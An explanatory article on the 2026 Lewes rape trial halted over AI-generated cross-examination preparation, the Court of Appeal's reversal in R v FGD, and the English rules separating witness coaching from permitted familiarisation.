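# The halted 2026 Lewes rape trial and the English rule against witness coaching

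## The trial and the documents found on the complainant's phone

In early 2026 a judge at Lewes Crown Court, in southern England, stopped a rape trial partway through because the complainant had prepared for cross-examination with documents apparently written by an AI chatbot. On 4 June 2026 three Court of Appeal judges reversed that order in *R v FGD* (2026) and ordered a retrial.

English law forbids witness coaching, which means preparing a witness on the substance of their evidence, for instance by suggesting answers. Both courts treated the documents as coaching, but the trial judge thought a fair trial had become impossible, while the appeal judges thought a jury could have looked at the documents and taken them into account.

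The letters FGD are random initials for the defendant. The appeal judges left out any detail that might identify the case so that they could publish their reasons before the retrial finished. They call the complainant, the person who alleges the offence, "C" and "they". They call the defendant "R", for respondent, because the prosecution brought the appeal.

### When the trial stopped

News of the case spread in late July, and some reports read as if the trial had only just ended. On 28 July, Canadian Lawyer reported in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* that the trial "was recently halted". The halt was some months old by then, and the appeal judges had reversed it almost eight weeks before the article appeared.

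The trial judge ordered a stay for abuse of process, which forbids a prosecution to go any further. The exact date of the order is not public, and the appeal judges did not mention it. Court of Appeal file numbers allow a rough estimate. The appeal in FGD is number 00902 of 2026. Number 00861, *R v Rhys Courtney* (2026), concerned a sentence that a judge in Nottingham passed on 4 March. Number 01267, *R v Monwar Hussain* (2026), concerned a stay that a judge in Norwich ordered on 1 April, and the appeal judges heard that case on 16 April. If the court numbers its cases in order of arrival, the FGD appeal reached it between 4 March and 16 April.

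The stay probably came shortly before that. Part 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 (*Prosecution appeals*) requires the prosecution to respond promptly to a ruling it wants to challenge, either by announcing an appeal or by asking for an adjournment to consider one. March 2026 is therefore the best guess for the stay, though the days just before or after that month are also possible.

The court discharged the jury after the prosecution gave notice of appeal, so the case needed a fresh trial even though the prosecution won the appeal. On 4 June the appeal judges directed that the case go before the senior judge of the relevant Crown Court within two weeks, and that the retrial be held as early as possible because the allegations were already "of some age". R stayed on unconditional bail.

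The trial had stopped well before commentary and news reports on it appeared in July 2026. Peters and Peters' *Don’t prompt the witness* (2026), a note by the law firm, was published on 26 July. The Telegraph's report has the date 27 July in its web address, and Human Events' *UK rape trial collapses after accuser admits using AI chatbot* (2026), on an American site, relayed it a day later. The Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, had also reported the ruling by 28 July, since Canadian Lawyer credited it as the source.

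### The allegation and the shape of the trial

In England, rape trials take place in the Crown Court before a judge and jury. The judge runs the trial and decides questions of law, and the jury decides whether the prosecution has proved its case. The judge at Lewes was Recorder Hay; a recorder is a part-time Crown Court judge.

Each witness first gives evidence-in-chief, the account they offer for the side that calls them. The other side's barrister then cross-examines them, testing that account with questions that are often hostile. In a rape case, the complainant's evidence-in-chief is usually a video of an interview recorded by police, known as an "Achieving Best Evidence" (ABE) interview, which the prosecution plays to the jury. The complainant does not have to repeat the whole account in court before the defence cross-examines them.

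Years can pass between the two stages. According to the Court of Appeal, police in the Norwich case filmed the complainant's interview in December 2020 and the trial began in March 2026. In the Lewes case, C was interviewed shortly after first complaining to the police. On the information before the appeal judges, that was some years before the trial and long before C turned to AI. This order matters a good deal to the appeal because the account the jury saw first was older than the AI documents. The appeal judges called C's evidence-in-chief "uncontaminated", meaning that nobody else's suggestions had altered it. Canadian Lawyer attributed that view to the Recorder, who by the appeal judges' account does not appear to have considered the point.

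C and R knew each other and had previously had casual consensual sex, which C had ended some weeks before the alleged rape. At the time of the alleged rape, C was affected by both drink and drugs. The prosecution argued that C would have refused sex with R, that C lacked the capacity to consent anyway, and that R would have seen as much from C's condition. The last point was relevant because, in English law, a defendant who reasonably believes that the other person consents is not guilty of rape.

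R's defence was that R had not penetrated C or, if R had, that C had consented. A defendant may argue both because the prosecution must prove penetration and the absence of consent.

The judges mentioned only casual sex between the two, but some reports described a closer history. Human Events wrote of a "consensual relationship", and Katsaros (2026), in *Βρετανία*, a short HuffPost Greece article that relayed the Daily Mail's coverage, described a couple who had split up.

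C was the only prosecution witness, though there were also text messages that C had sent to friends at the time. Having only one witness is unusual. In the Norwich trial, where the complainant also said that they had been too intoxicated to consent, five other people described the complainant's condition to the jury in person and the court heard written statements from two more. R's barrister, Christopher Whitehouse, told the appeal judges that without C there was no other evidence. Anything that cast doubt on C's answers therefore threatened the whole case.

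### From a question about whereabouts to a full download

The AI documents came to light by accident, at the end of a chain of events that had nothing to do with AI.

During cross-examination the defence challenged C about where C had been at a particular time on the evening in question. After court that day C went home, apparently searched their own cloud storage, and put together screenshots to show where they had been and when. The next day the prosecution applied to recall C to give further evidence, so that the jury could have the new material.

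In response, the defence asked to see a full download of C's phone. Such requests rest on the prosecution's duty of disclosure, which requires it to give the defence material that might weaken the prosecution case or help the defence. The Recorder ordered the download and adjourned the trial for some days while it took place. The appeal judges had no transcript of his reasons, and they expressed some concern about the breadth of the order. When they asked why it had been so wide, counsel told them that there had already been worries about how well the police had investigated phone material, and that C's last-minute and seemingly piecemeal selection of screenshots had made those worries worse.

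Several published accounts get this sequence slightly wrong, in ways that affect how C's conduct looks. Peters and Peters have C producing the screenshots during cross-examination, but C found them overnight, after the challenge, and the prosecution asked to put them before the jury. Simmons and Simmons, another law firm, write in *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) that the screenshots show where C and the defendant had been together. This seems to be a misreading of the judgment's gender-neutral "they", which refers to C alone. Nothing in the judges' account suggests that the screenshots recorded R's movements.

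### What the documents contained

The download contained two documents. Over several pages, they summarised what C had recalled of the night and then listed questions in the form of a cross-examination, each with a suggested answer.

The judges quoted the opening at some length to convey its personal, solicitous tone. The writer, who may have been a person or a machine, begins, "Before we go through this I want to check in with you again". The writer then tells C that this night is "the heart of the case", acknowledges how hard it is to go through it in such detail, and asks C to have someone with them, or at least available, that day.

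A two-step plan follows. The first step was to combine everything C had shared about the night into one clear picture, so that C could see "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The second was to go through "every question a defence lawyer might ask with suggested answers". The favourable verdict on C's account therefore came before the summary that was meant to support it.

A few words in this opening hint at a longer exchange. The writer is checking in "again", refers to the night as one "section", and relies on things that C had already shared. C had probably been through at least one earlier round of preparation, perhaps on other parts of the case. However, the judges mentioned no other sections, so this inference may be wrong.

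After the summary came 24 questions, which the judges described as "highly pertinent". The judgment gives four of the headings over them:

- "On what happened that night"
- "On Consent and Capacity"
- "On Physical Evidence"
- "On Your Behaviour After"

The judges gave these four as examples, so there may have been others, but they cover most of what the jury had to decide. The prosecution used the terms consent and capacity, and physical evidence would be relevant to R's claim that no penetration took place. Defence lawyers in rape trials often cross-examine complainants about their behaviour afterwards, and may suggest that it does not fit the allegation.

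The judgment does not reproduce any of the 24 questions or suggested answers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the answers kept to what C had already said, tidied it, or added to it. The judges also did not compare the suggested answers with those C gave in court. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article in the Queensland Law Society's journal, describes the suggested answers as drawn from C's statement. That may be correct, but the judges described only a summary of what C had recalled, and did not mention C giving the chatbot a police statement or any other case document.

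The Recorder had the full text, and he went through the questions with the prosecution's barrister before he decided that they were coaching.

### Who or what wrote them

When asked after the discovery who they had been communicating with, C replied, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The judgment contains no other explanation from C and does not specify what the "stuff" was, which AI tool C used, or what C asked it to do.

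The defence did not accept that answer and argued that the questions and answers might have come in a message from a real person. The Recorder left the question open because he was satisfied that the material was evidence of coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else". The appeal proceeded on the assumption, made for the purposes of argument, that AI had generated the documents in response to C's prompts, but no court has made a finding on this. *AI as witness coach*, a commentary on the ruling by the law firm Slaughter and May, overstates the position when it reports that "it was found" that C had fed material into an AI tool.

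In his ruling, the Recorder referred to "the contents of that email in combination with the notes". The appeal judges quoted those words without explaining them. The email might have come from another person, or it might equally have been a chatbot's output that C had sent to their own address to read later. It is impossible to tell which without the document itself.

The tone of the opening does not settle the question either. It resembles the way chatbots respond when people discuss something painful, but a kind friend or a support worker could have written the same lines. On the whole, C's explanation seems more probable. It is simple, C gave it when asked, and chatbots readily produce this kind of elaborate format (a check on C's wellbeing, a summary, two dozen questions under headings). The defence still had a real reason to press the point, because a human helper might also have talked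 to C in person or by telephone, and no download would have recovered those conversations.

Farringdon Law's *Chris Whitehouse successfully applies to stay a prosecution mid-trial* appears to be the defence's own announcement of its success, and it does not mention AI. The undated notice, from the barrister's chambers, was written while the appeal was pending. It does not identify the case, but the barrister, the charge and the course of events all match. According to the notice, fresh disclosure had satisfied the judge that the complainant "had received coaching" on likely defence questions about the core of the case. The notice does not say who or what did the coaching, and the defence also left that open in court.

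Later accounts add details that the judgment does not support. In Proctor's version, C "asked a free tool for help the night before". The judges did not know which tool C had used, so they could not have known whether it was free, and they gave no date for its use. The only event they placed overnight was C's search for the screenshots, after cross-examination had begun. Katsaros says C asked the chatbot how to present the account of the night and sought guidance on consent and physical evidence. Those subjects are headings in the documents, but the judges said of what C had typed, "We do not know the nature of those prompts."

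The difference could affect how one judges C. Someone who asks a chatbot what happens in cross-examination and is given a script has behaved differently from someone who asks for the most convincing answers, but either request could have produced these documents.

Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony* says the court warned about "AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini". The appeal judges advised witnesses against using AI to prepare their evidence but named no product. Eastern Eye also calls the material found on the phone "chat logs", but the judges had two documents and no record of C's side of the exchange.

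The same article attributes to the judges a warning that an honest witness might shift the emphasis of their evidence after reading a chatbot's responses, and Human Events also presents the remark about honest witnesses as the judges' own comment on the case. But Lady Justice May, who gave the judgment, was quoting a 2005 decision, *R v Momodou and Limani*, which concerned coaching by people.

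## What the rule against coaching forbids and what familiarisation allows

Lady Justice May quoted *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), usually shortened to *Momodou*, a Court of Appeal decision that remains the leading English authority on preparing witnesses for criminal trials. The three judges restated the ban on witness coaching. They also encouraged witness familiarisation, which means explaining how a court works and how people give evidence there, without discussing the evidence in the case.

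### The training of the Yarl's Wood officers

The case arose from a riot at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire, on the night of 14 February 2002. The centre had opened about three months earlier, and most of its staff were custody officers working for a private company, Group 4. That evening officers refused to let a female detainee go to church in another wing, and in the struggle that followed they brought her to the floor. Male detainees saw this through the window of a locked security door, and the window was soon shattered. Some detainees took control of the centre, the violence lasted several hours, and fire destroyed half the building.

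Henry Momodou and Beher Limani, two of the detainees, stood trial at Harrow Crown Court for violent disorder. The trial lasted almost four months, and the jury convicted both men in August 2003. The prosecution relied largely on the custody officers, several of whom had to identify the men behind the security door and say what each had done there.

Their accounts differed in some details. One officer saw Momodou punch the window with his fist. Another believed the window broke when a piece of metal Momodou had been holding came through it. A third thought a chair leg had broken it, and a fourth blamed a different defendant. Honest witnesses to a frightening event often differ like this, and the differences help a jury decide how far to rely on each witness. If the witnesses practise together before giving evidence, those differences may disappear.

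Group 4's solicitors had arranged training that some of the officers attended. Robins's *Court unawares*, an article for The Lawyer, named the training company as Bond Solon. The fullest description is in Athwal's *Yarl's Wood trial*, a comment piece for the Institute of Race Relations that was sympathetic to the defendants. The officers worked through a case study about a fictional "Butlins Detention Centre" for asylum seekers (Butlin's is a British chain of holiday camps), and nobody kept a record of what they discussed. A legal database's summary, *Regina v Momodou and Limani*, describes the exercise as practice in giving evidence about a scenario designed to reflect some of the real incidents.

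The training did not obviously work. According to Athwal, one officer had at least six hours of it, and the prosecution's own barrister still called that officer the "worst witness ever seen".

Other events besides the training might have altered the staff's accounts. Athwal also reports debriefings after the fire, counselling sessions that went ahead against the prosecution's advice, and a display of 50 detainees' photographs in the Group 4 office. A trainee psychologist identified one defendant only after seeing a newspaper picture of him in handcuffs, and the trial judge excluded that evidence.

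Both sides at the trial accepted that the training had been "wholly inappropriate and improper". The judge let the case continue but condemned the training in front of the jury. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in February 2005.

### Why the ban covers training one witness alone

Lord Justice Judge gave the reasons for the ban in paragraph 61 of the judgment, a passage the Court of Appeal reproduced in full in *FGD*. Prosecutors' guidance quotes the same passage but numbers it paragraph 48.

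He began with what witnesses may learn from each other. Witnesses should not discuss their evidence among themselves, and nobody should show one witness another's statement. He cited four earlier cases for this, whose effect the database summary gives in a line or two each:

- *Richardson* (1971): nobody should disclose one witness's statement to another.
- *Arif* (1993): courts should discourage potential witnesses from discussing their evidence before trial.
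- *Skinner* (1993): witnesses should not rehearse their evidence together before going into court, although police officers may confer when they write up their notebooks straight after an event.
- *Shaw* (2002): witnesses should neither discuss their evidence nor see each other's statements.

The aim is for each witness to give their own evidence, "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said". Judge applied this to informal conversations as well as formal meetings. He reasoned that keeping witnesses apart makes it harder for one to tailor an account to fit the others, and protects witnesses from an unfounded suspicion that they have done so.

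The ban on training does not follow automatically from these principles, although Judge called it "the logical consequence" of them. All four cases concern one witness learning what another has said. A trainer who knows nothing about the case has no other witness's account to pass on, so the principles do not by themselves explain why one-to-one training with such a person should be forbidden.

Judge answered that a witness can learn from the training itself what people want to hear. Even when the trainer knows nothing about the facts, the witness may sense, perhaps unconsciously, that part of their account does not quite fit the other evidence or is "not quite what is required".

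A made-up example shows how this could happen. A witness says in a practice session, "I think the door was shut." The trainer, playing the defence barrister, replies, "So you aren't sure?" The trainer has suggested no answer and knows nothing about the door. But the witness has learned that "I think" gets challenged, and in court may say "The door was shut" instead.

According to Judge, an honest witness may then shift the emphasis of their evidence to accommodate a version that seems more accurate or better remembered, while a dishonest one will quickly work out how to "improve" the story. The honest witness is harder for a court to deal with, because there is no lie to expose and the witness may sincerely believe the altered version.

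In Judge's view, training several witnesses to the same event together makes all this much worse, because they may bring their accounts into line, deliberately or without noticing.

He accepted that none of this was inevitable. The judges banned training because the risk to accuracy is constant, so a court can find that somebody coached a witness without finding that the witness's evidence changed. A judge who finds coaching still has to decide what to do about it, and the two courts in C's case disagreed on that.

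The ban is also wider than some short descriptions of it. Christopher Coltart KC, a London barrister who specialises in business crime, describes coaching as suggesting to witnesses what their evidence should be (Coltart, 2025). That is a reasonable summary for a practical guide, but it leaves out the situation that worried Judge most in one-to-one training, in which a witness adjusts their evidence without anyone suggesting a change.

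The words "so far as practicable" allow for the fact that every witness talks to someone before reaching court. In *The Well-educated Witness*, Soanes (2014), a barrister who has trained witnesses, points out that friends, relatives, medical staff and lawyers' assistants can all influence a person's account before any trainer appears. Police interviewers also shape it through the questions they choose. Soanes therefore reads the judges' language about uncontaminated evidence as a ban on rehearsal, and not as a sign that they thought witnesses' memories were free of outside influence. That seems right, since a literal ban on such influence would disqualify almost every witness.

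### What familiarisation covers

The *Momodou* judges did not want witnesses to arrive ignorant of how the court works. Familiarisation may cover the layout of the courtroom, the likely order of events while the witness gives evidence, and a balanced account of each participant's role. *Witness Training* (Potter, 2005), a summary for police officers, adds that the judges approved of sensible preparation to reduce nervous tension.

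Much familiarisation is free and routine. The Witness Service, which the charity Citizens Advice runs, offers witnesses on either side a visit to the court before the trial and practical support on the day.

Barristers may also give witnesses simple advice about how to answer. *Witness Preparation* (2005), an ethics note from the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, lists this advice: listen to the question, answer the question actually put, speak clearly and slowly, and avoid irrelevant comments. The Council's ethics committee, which last reviewed the note in November 2025, acknowledges that the judges in *Momodou* did not expressly deal with such advice. The committee treats it as part of familiarisation because it helps the court to hear the evidence without wasting time.

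The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, goes further in its guidance for prosecutors, *Speaking to Witnesses at Court*. Prosecutors should encourage witnesses to ask for a question again if they do not understand it, and to request a break if they need one. They should also tell witnesses that not remembering is no sign of weakness, and that a witness who does not remember should say so. This last advice works against the pressure in the example of the door, because the witness knows it is acceptable to stay unsure.

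Witnesses may reread their own statements, and prosecutors are supposed to encourage it. Those who gave a video interview may refresh their memory from that. The CPS wants witnesses to know that giving evidence is not a "memory game" and that they may in some circumstances look at their statement in the witness box. The Bar Council likewise sees no objection in civil cases to showing witnesses their own earlier statements before they testify. Rereading affects what a person remembers on the day, but the words are the witness's own, and the other side normally has a copy and can point out any change.

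In *R v Salisbury*, a 2004 case that the Court of Appeal praised, Mr Justice Pitchford explained why familiarisation is fair. Witnesses in the case had received it, which posed a difficulty for the defence because a prepared witness may perform better. According to the summary *Regina v Salisbury*, Pitchford replied that the witnesses had gained knowledge of the process, which would help them give a coherent account in the right order but gave them no unfair advantage over anyone else. He doubted that a jury's final view of a witness's credibility would depend on an easy or confident manner.

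That last point reflects a judge's confidence in juries, and people who pay for witness training evidently think manner makes some difference. The case for familiarisation does not depend on that point, though. Soanes describes an experiment in which barristers cross-examined sixty adults about a mock crime, and those who had read guidance on cross-examination beforehand gave more accurate answers and made fewer errors.

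Expert witnesses have slightly more freedom. Crime-scene officers and others who give technical evidence may learn to explain it clearly to a jury and to resist pressure to go beyond their expertise. According to Potter, the judges added that nobody should arrange such training in connection with a forthcoming trial.

### Outside programmes

Some companies and barristers' chambers sell familiarisation sessions, and the judges in *Momodou* set conditions for these because the Yarl's Wood training had gone so badly wrong. The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005) set them out a few days after the judgment, and the Bar Council's note repeats them with some additions. The main ones are:

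- A solicitor or barrister with experience of criminal justice should normally run or supervise the programme.
- Nobody who provides it should have personal knowledge of the matters in dispute.
- The material should bear no similarity at all to the issues in the case, and nothing in it should trigger the witness's memory of the events.
- If anyone starts to discuss the case, the trainer must stop the discussion, explain why it is improper, warn of the danger to the evidence and make a note of the warning.
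- The organisers should record who attended and who was responsible, and keep all the written material.

Bond Solon's session for the Yarl's Wood officers would have failed at least two of these tests, because its fictional detention centre closely resembled the real one and nobody kept records.

Organisers of familiarisation for prosecution witnesses should send the CPS a written proposal in advance and change it if the CPS thinks it goes too far. For defence witnesses, the defence should get a barrister's written advice first. The Bar Council also recommends that the people attending sign a statement that the material does not resemble any case in which they may be a witness. Afterwards, the organisers give relevant documents to the prosecutor or, for defence witnesses, to the court.

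The judges also said that defence lawyers have a professional duty to tell the trial judge about any outside familiarisation, and that the prosecution will then learn of it too. The Bar Council's committee considers that prosecution barristers have an equivalent duty to tell the judge and the defence.

Coltart finds the duty on the defence "troubling". A defendant in a criminal case normally has to reveal only limited information before trial, and Coltart can find nothing in statute, the Criminal Procedure Rules or the barristers' code of conduct that requires disclosure of witness training. The Bar Council's note cannot create such a requirement, since the committee states that the note is not official guidance under the code. If the defence discloses the training, the prosecution may cross-examine the defendant about it in front of the jury, which could make proper preparation look like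 an attempt to cheat.

Part of this objection is overstated. The *Momodou* judges themselves described the duty as a professional one, so it did not originate with the Bar Council. But the appeal was about training for prosecution witnesses, and its outcome did not depend on what the defence must disclose. A later court would therefore be freer to reconsider this part of the guidance than a ruling that decided the appeal.

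Coltart says it would take a "brave (perhaps foolish) advocate" to ignore the guidance. The suggested workaround has four steps. The trial barrister approves the materials in advance. The trainer then signs a statement that the session took place and will not help anyone to give specious evidence. The defence discloses the statement and the materials. Finally, the defence asks the judge to rule before trial that the training followed the guidance, is irrelevant, and should not be mentioned in front of the jury. Coltart calls this "a bit clunky" and thinks the guidance needs updating.

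Few complainants will attend a session of this kind. Soanes, who has run them, says that one-to-one sessions are expensive and are usually bought by parties to high-value civil disputes, whose witnesses are often already used to pressure and public speaking.

### Mock cross-examination and "specious" evidence

A programme may include a mock cross-examination, in which a barrister with no part in the case questions the witness as an opponent would. The Bar Council allows this only if the purpose is to make the witness more familiar with giving evidence and more confident about it. The barrister must take all necessary steps to ensure that the mock case's facts are not the same as, or similar to, those of any case in which the witness may appear. A complainant in a rape case could therefore practise on an invented dispute over a damaged car, but not on an invented rape that followed an evening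 of drinking.

Witnesses should not design the exercise themselves either. Soanes reports that in *Ultraframe v Fielding*, a 2005 civil case, the judge approved of mock cross-examination but warned that it was highly undesirable for potential witnesses to put together their own case study or choose the topics. A witness who chooses the topics will naturally pick ones that worry them, and those are likely to come from the real case.

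Even when the exercise uses facts unrelated to the case, a barrister must refuse to take part if there is any risk that it will add a "specious quality" to the evidence. Specious evidence sounds convincing but is wrong. The idea goes back to Pitchford's ruling in *Salisbury*. According to Soanes, Pitchford said that proper training should not be able to turn a lying but incompetent witness into a lying but impressive one.

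It is hard to see how any practice session could fully meet this demanding standard, because practice that calms an honest witness will also calm a dishonest one. A workable version of the test would probably depend on what the trainer teaches. Showing a witness what it is like to face three questions in one is acceptable. Teaching them to pause before a difficult answer so that it looks considered, or to repeat a phrase because it sounds sincere, would be much harder to defend.

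### The rules that bind barristers

Barristers face discipline if they break the rule against coaching. Rule C9.4 in the handbook of their regulator, the Bar Standards Board, forbids them to rehearse or practise with a witness, or to coach one, "in respect of their evidence". The rule covers rehearsal even when the barrister suggests nothing. The words "in respect of their evidence" leave room for a mock cross-examination on unrelated facts, because the witness practises answering questions without going over their own evidence.

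Related rules deal with more blatant misconduct. Barristers may not encourage a witness to give misleading or untruthful evidence, or draft a statement containing facts that they do not reasonably believe the witness would give in person. Trying to persuade a witness to change their evidence can also be contempt of court, though persuading them to tell the truth might not be. A judge may punish anyone for contempt, not only lawyers.

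Rule C9.4 does not apply to a friend who goes through likely questions with a witness, although a court may still regard this as coaching when weighing the evidence.

The rules allow barristers to tell a witness that other evidence appears to conflict with the witness's account, and to warn that a court could find a particular point hard to accept. If the witness sticks to the account, the barrister should record it in the statement. This is in tension with paragraph 61, where the danger was that witnesses would notice where their evidence did not fit. These discussions are probably allowed because they happen while somebody is still taking down the witness's account, and because they result in a written statement that the other side can examine.

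*R v Sarwar*, a 2013 appeal that Soanes discusses, shows how easily such a conversation can go wrong. An accomplice who had become a prosecution witness gave several inconsistent statements over 48 police interviews. The prosecution's barrister asked police to interview the witness again to clear up the inconsistencies, and police warned that these might lead to attacks on the witness's credibility.

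The Court of Appeal held that this interview should never have taken place. The jury had lost the chance to see the witness deal "freshly" with difficult questions about the inconsistencies. But the judges did not regard it as "frank witness coaching", because nobody had advised the witness on how to answer questions or conducted a practice cross-examination. They upheld the conviction. *Sarwar* therefore provides two practical signs of outright coaching and shows that a court may criticise preparation that has neither.

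### What prosecutors may say about the defence

The most contested part of the CPS guidance is how much a witness may learn about the defence case before cross-examination. Prosecutors may tell witnesses its general nature, such as consent, self-defence or mistaken identity. They must not discuss the facts behind it, speculate about particular questions or talk about how to answer them.

In the Lewes case, this would have allowed a prosecutor to tell C that R denied penetration and said that, if it had happened, C had consented. The prosecutor could not have added, "They will probably ask why you sent that text."

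Under the guidance's safeguards, the prosecutor tells the witness that nothing they hear should affect what they say, and discourages them from responding. In the Crown Court, a CPS employee should be present to help record the conversation. The prosecution's duty of disclosure applies to anything the witness does say.

Witnesses may also be told that the defence has received private records about them, such as medical or counselling notes, or that the judge has allowed questions about their sexual history. The prosecutor may not discuss the details of the records or how the defence might use them.

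When the CPS published a draft in January 2015, criminal barristers objected strongly. Tony Cross QC, then chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers who prosecute and defend, set out the case against it in the barristers' magazine Counsel. He argued that the prosecution has to prove its case and that warning a witness about the likely defence is not part of its job. He believed there was an absolute bar on such warnings and that it should remain.

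Cross also had practical objections. Some trials have twenty witnesses of fact, or several defendants who blame each other, and it was unclear how much of each defence a prosecutor would have to explain. If a conversation went wrong, the court might have to discharge the jury and the barrister might become a witness.

The Criminal Bar Association's *Speaking to Witnesses at Court*, its formal response to the consultation, pointed out that where the complainant and defendant know each other, the defence often knows things that the complainant has not told the police. This is particularly relevant in rape cases. The association preferred that police question witnesses carefully and objectively at the start, so that cross-examination would not surprise them later. It saw no purpose in telling a witness about the defence shortly before they gave evidence.

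Kingsley Napley, a law firm that defends people in criminal cases, distinguished between supporting witnesses and aiding them. The firm complained that the CPS had overlooked a basic reason for cross-examination, which is that not all witnesses tell the truth.

Alison Saunders, then head of the CPS, replied to the critics in the same issue of Counsel. Witnesses had often told her that not knowing what would happen in court was worse than giving evidence. She argued that cross-examination was "not about ambush", and that witnesses' reactions in court would still be unrehearsed but less distorted by shock. She added that prosecutors had been interviewing complainants in sexual offence cases before trial for some years, without any rise in rehearsed evidence or unfair trials.

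Saunders gave no figures for that claim, and rehearsed evidence is hard to count because successful rehearsal leaves little trace. On the general defence, though, Saunders's argument is more convincing. A complainant who knew the defendant will usually expect him to say that the sex was consensual, and hearing the word "consent" from a prosecutor does not tell the complainant how to answer any question. Cross's argument is stronger against disclosing anything more specific, since a witness who knows which document or incident will come up has time to prepare an explanation.

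The CPS seems to have partly conceded this point. In its draft, the CPS (2015) wanted witnesses to be aware of any material the defence had that might form the basis of cross-examination. The current guidance omits that broad wording.

After trials in Sheffield, Ipswich, Liverpool and Teesside, the CPS introduced the procedure nationally on 27 June 2016. Counsel reported that 89.5% of witnesses in the trial areas were satisfied or fairly satisfied with the support they received. This figure does not measure whether their evidence was more accurate. Mark Fenhalls QC, who then chaired the Criminal Bar Association, called much of the guidance sensible but warned that parts of it might make convictions less likely. He told barristers to approach it "with caution".

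The Bar Council's current position is close to the CPS's. Its committee sees nothing improper in telling prosecution witnesses the nature of the defence case so that they can make further statements.

The table below lists what people who help a witness in a criminal case may and may not do. The rows on the defence case and private records come from the CPS guidance for prosecutors, and the row on mock cross-examination comes from the Bar Council.

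| Subject | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Court procedure | Showing the witness the courtroom and explaining who does what | Using the visit to go over the witness's evidence |
| Answering questions | Advising the witness to listen, ask for clarification and admit to not remembering | Discussing likely questions about the case and how to answer them |
| Statements | Encouraging the witness to review their own statement or video interview | Showing them another witness's statement |
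| The defence case | Naming its general nature, such as consent | Discussing the facts behind it |
| Private records | Telling the witness that the defence has them | Discussing the details or how the defence may use them |
| Mock cross-examination | Practising on unrelated facts | Practising on the facts of the case or similar ones |

### "Forbidden in all jurisdictions"

Lawyers in the United States may rehearse witnesses on the evidence they are about to give. Lady Justice May's introduction to the passage from *Momodou*, "Witness training is forbidden in all jurisdictions," is therefore wrong if it refers to the whole world. An article in Counsel describes American lawyers building entire mock courtrooms and cross-examining witnesses on their actual testimony. American lawyers still may not help a witness to lie, but much of what the right-hand column of the table lists as forbidden is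 ordinary trial preparation in the United States.

Soanes places the common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, on a scale with the United States at the permissive end and England and Wales at the cautious end. Countries in between do not approve of open coaching but let trial lawyers support their own witnesses before they testify.

History partly explains English caution. Well into the twentieth century, witnesses in England commonly met the barrister for their side only when they began to give evidence, because a solicitor had prepared the case. English judges also tend to believe that a jury can judge testimony best when witnesses are challenged in court without partisan preparation beforehand. Soanes regards the difference between countries as one of procedure more than ethics. His view usefully corrects the tone of some English judgments, since American courts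 are also trying to find the truth, but by a different method.

Lady Justice May probably meant "jurisdiction" in a narrower sense that English lawyers also use, a branch of the courts' work such as criminal, civil or family cases. Her next sentence introduces *Momodou* as a summary of the dangers "in the context of a criminal case", which makes most sense if she had just been speaking about all kinds of case. Slaughter and May describe the ban on coaching in English civil proceedings as firmly established, and Simmons and Simmons cite *Ultraframe* for the same point.

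The civil rule has a somewhat different basis. Witnesses in civil cases commonly read and respond to each other's statements, which *Richardson* and *Shaw* forbid in criminal cases. Civil courts have therefore given up much of the separation between witnesses from which Judge began his reasoning, but they still prohibit coaching, on the principle that witnesses should give their own honest recollection in their own words.

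Proctor notes that the Chief Justice of Western Australia applied paragraph 61 of *Momodou* in *Majinski v Western Australia* in 2013, and judges in Ireland and the Bahamas have also cited *Momodou*.

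## Why the AI documents counted as coaching

The hearing at Lewes on whether to stop the trial opened with a long discussion of what coaching is. After going through this with the prosecution's trial barrister, Mr Lamb, Recorder Hay found that the documents were evidence of coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else".

He therefore judged the documents by their contents, whoever wrote them. One way to check his conclusion is to ask whether a barrister would have been allowed to do the same for C. The rules for barristers do not bind witnesses or software, but they are the most detailed account of where English lawyers think preparation becomes coaching.

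### What a barrister could have done for C

The documents gave C a summary of the night, a favourable opinion of the account, a list of likely questions and a set of answers.

The suggested answers are the easiest part to classify as coaching. The Bar Council warns barristers against coaching a client on the "right" answer. They must also avoid anything that could be taken as suggesting what a witness should say, or how to say it, on any question. Those warnings appear in the section of its note on civil cases, but the Council derives them from *Momodou*. The Australian barristers' rule set out in Hearsay's *Integrity of Evidence* fits the documents even more closely, because it prohibits coaching a witness by "advising what answers the witness should give" to questions that might come up.

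Suggesting an answer to a witness can be coaching even if the answer is true. Suppose a lawyer is likely to ask, "Why didn't you call anyone?" The witness's own answer might be "I don't know", but a helper suggests "I was in shock", which may be right. If the witness says that in court, the jury hears the helper's explanation. An honest witness may adopt it because it seems to make sense of what happened, and a dishonest one because it sounds better. Lord Justice Judge described both dangers in *Momodou*.

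A barrister could not have given C the questions either, even without answers. The Bar Council says that priming an anxious witness with suggested questions "would clearly infringe" the rule against rehearsal and coaching. It thinks very general reassurance is probably acceptable, such as telling a parent in a family case that a particular incident may come up. Civil lawyers may also ask their clients about topics likely to arise in cross-examination and discuss weaknesses in the evidence.

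Roughly, therefore, a witness may be told the topics they could be asked about, but not the likely questions. "They may ask about your messages" only names a topic. "Why did you send a friendly message the next morning?" shows the witness how they will be challenged and gives them time to prepare an explanation. Some of the headings in C's documents, such as "On Physical Evidence", might have been acceptable on their own, but the questions beneath them were not.

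It is harder to say whether the summary counted as coaching, because other people often help witnesses organise their accounts. Dolan and Hill (2026) note in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that police officers properly write statements from what witnesses tell them, and that lawyers commonly help with drafting. The contents must still be the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read the statement, or hear it read, and sign it as true.

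The judge in *Regina v Salisbury* saw nothing unfair in familiarisation that helped witnesses put events in order, but those witnesses had to do the ordering themselves. When someone else does it, they may add connections that the witness never made. A witness who remembers being in a taxi and then on a sofa, but not going inside, may read in a summary, "The taxi dropped you off and you went inside and sat down." *Proctor* similarly warns Australian law firms about using a chatbot to tidy a draft statement, and advises them to keep the first draft so that they can show nothing was invented.

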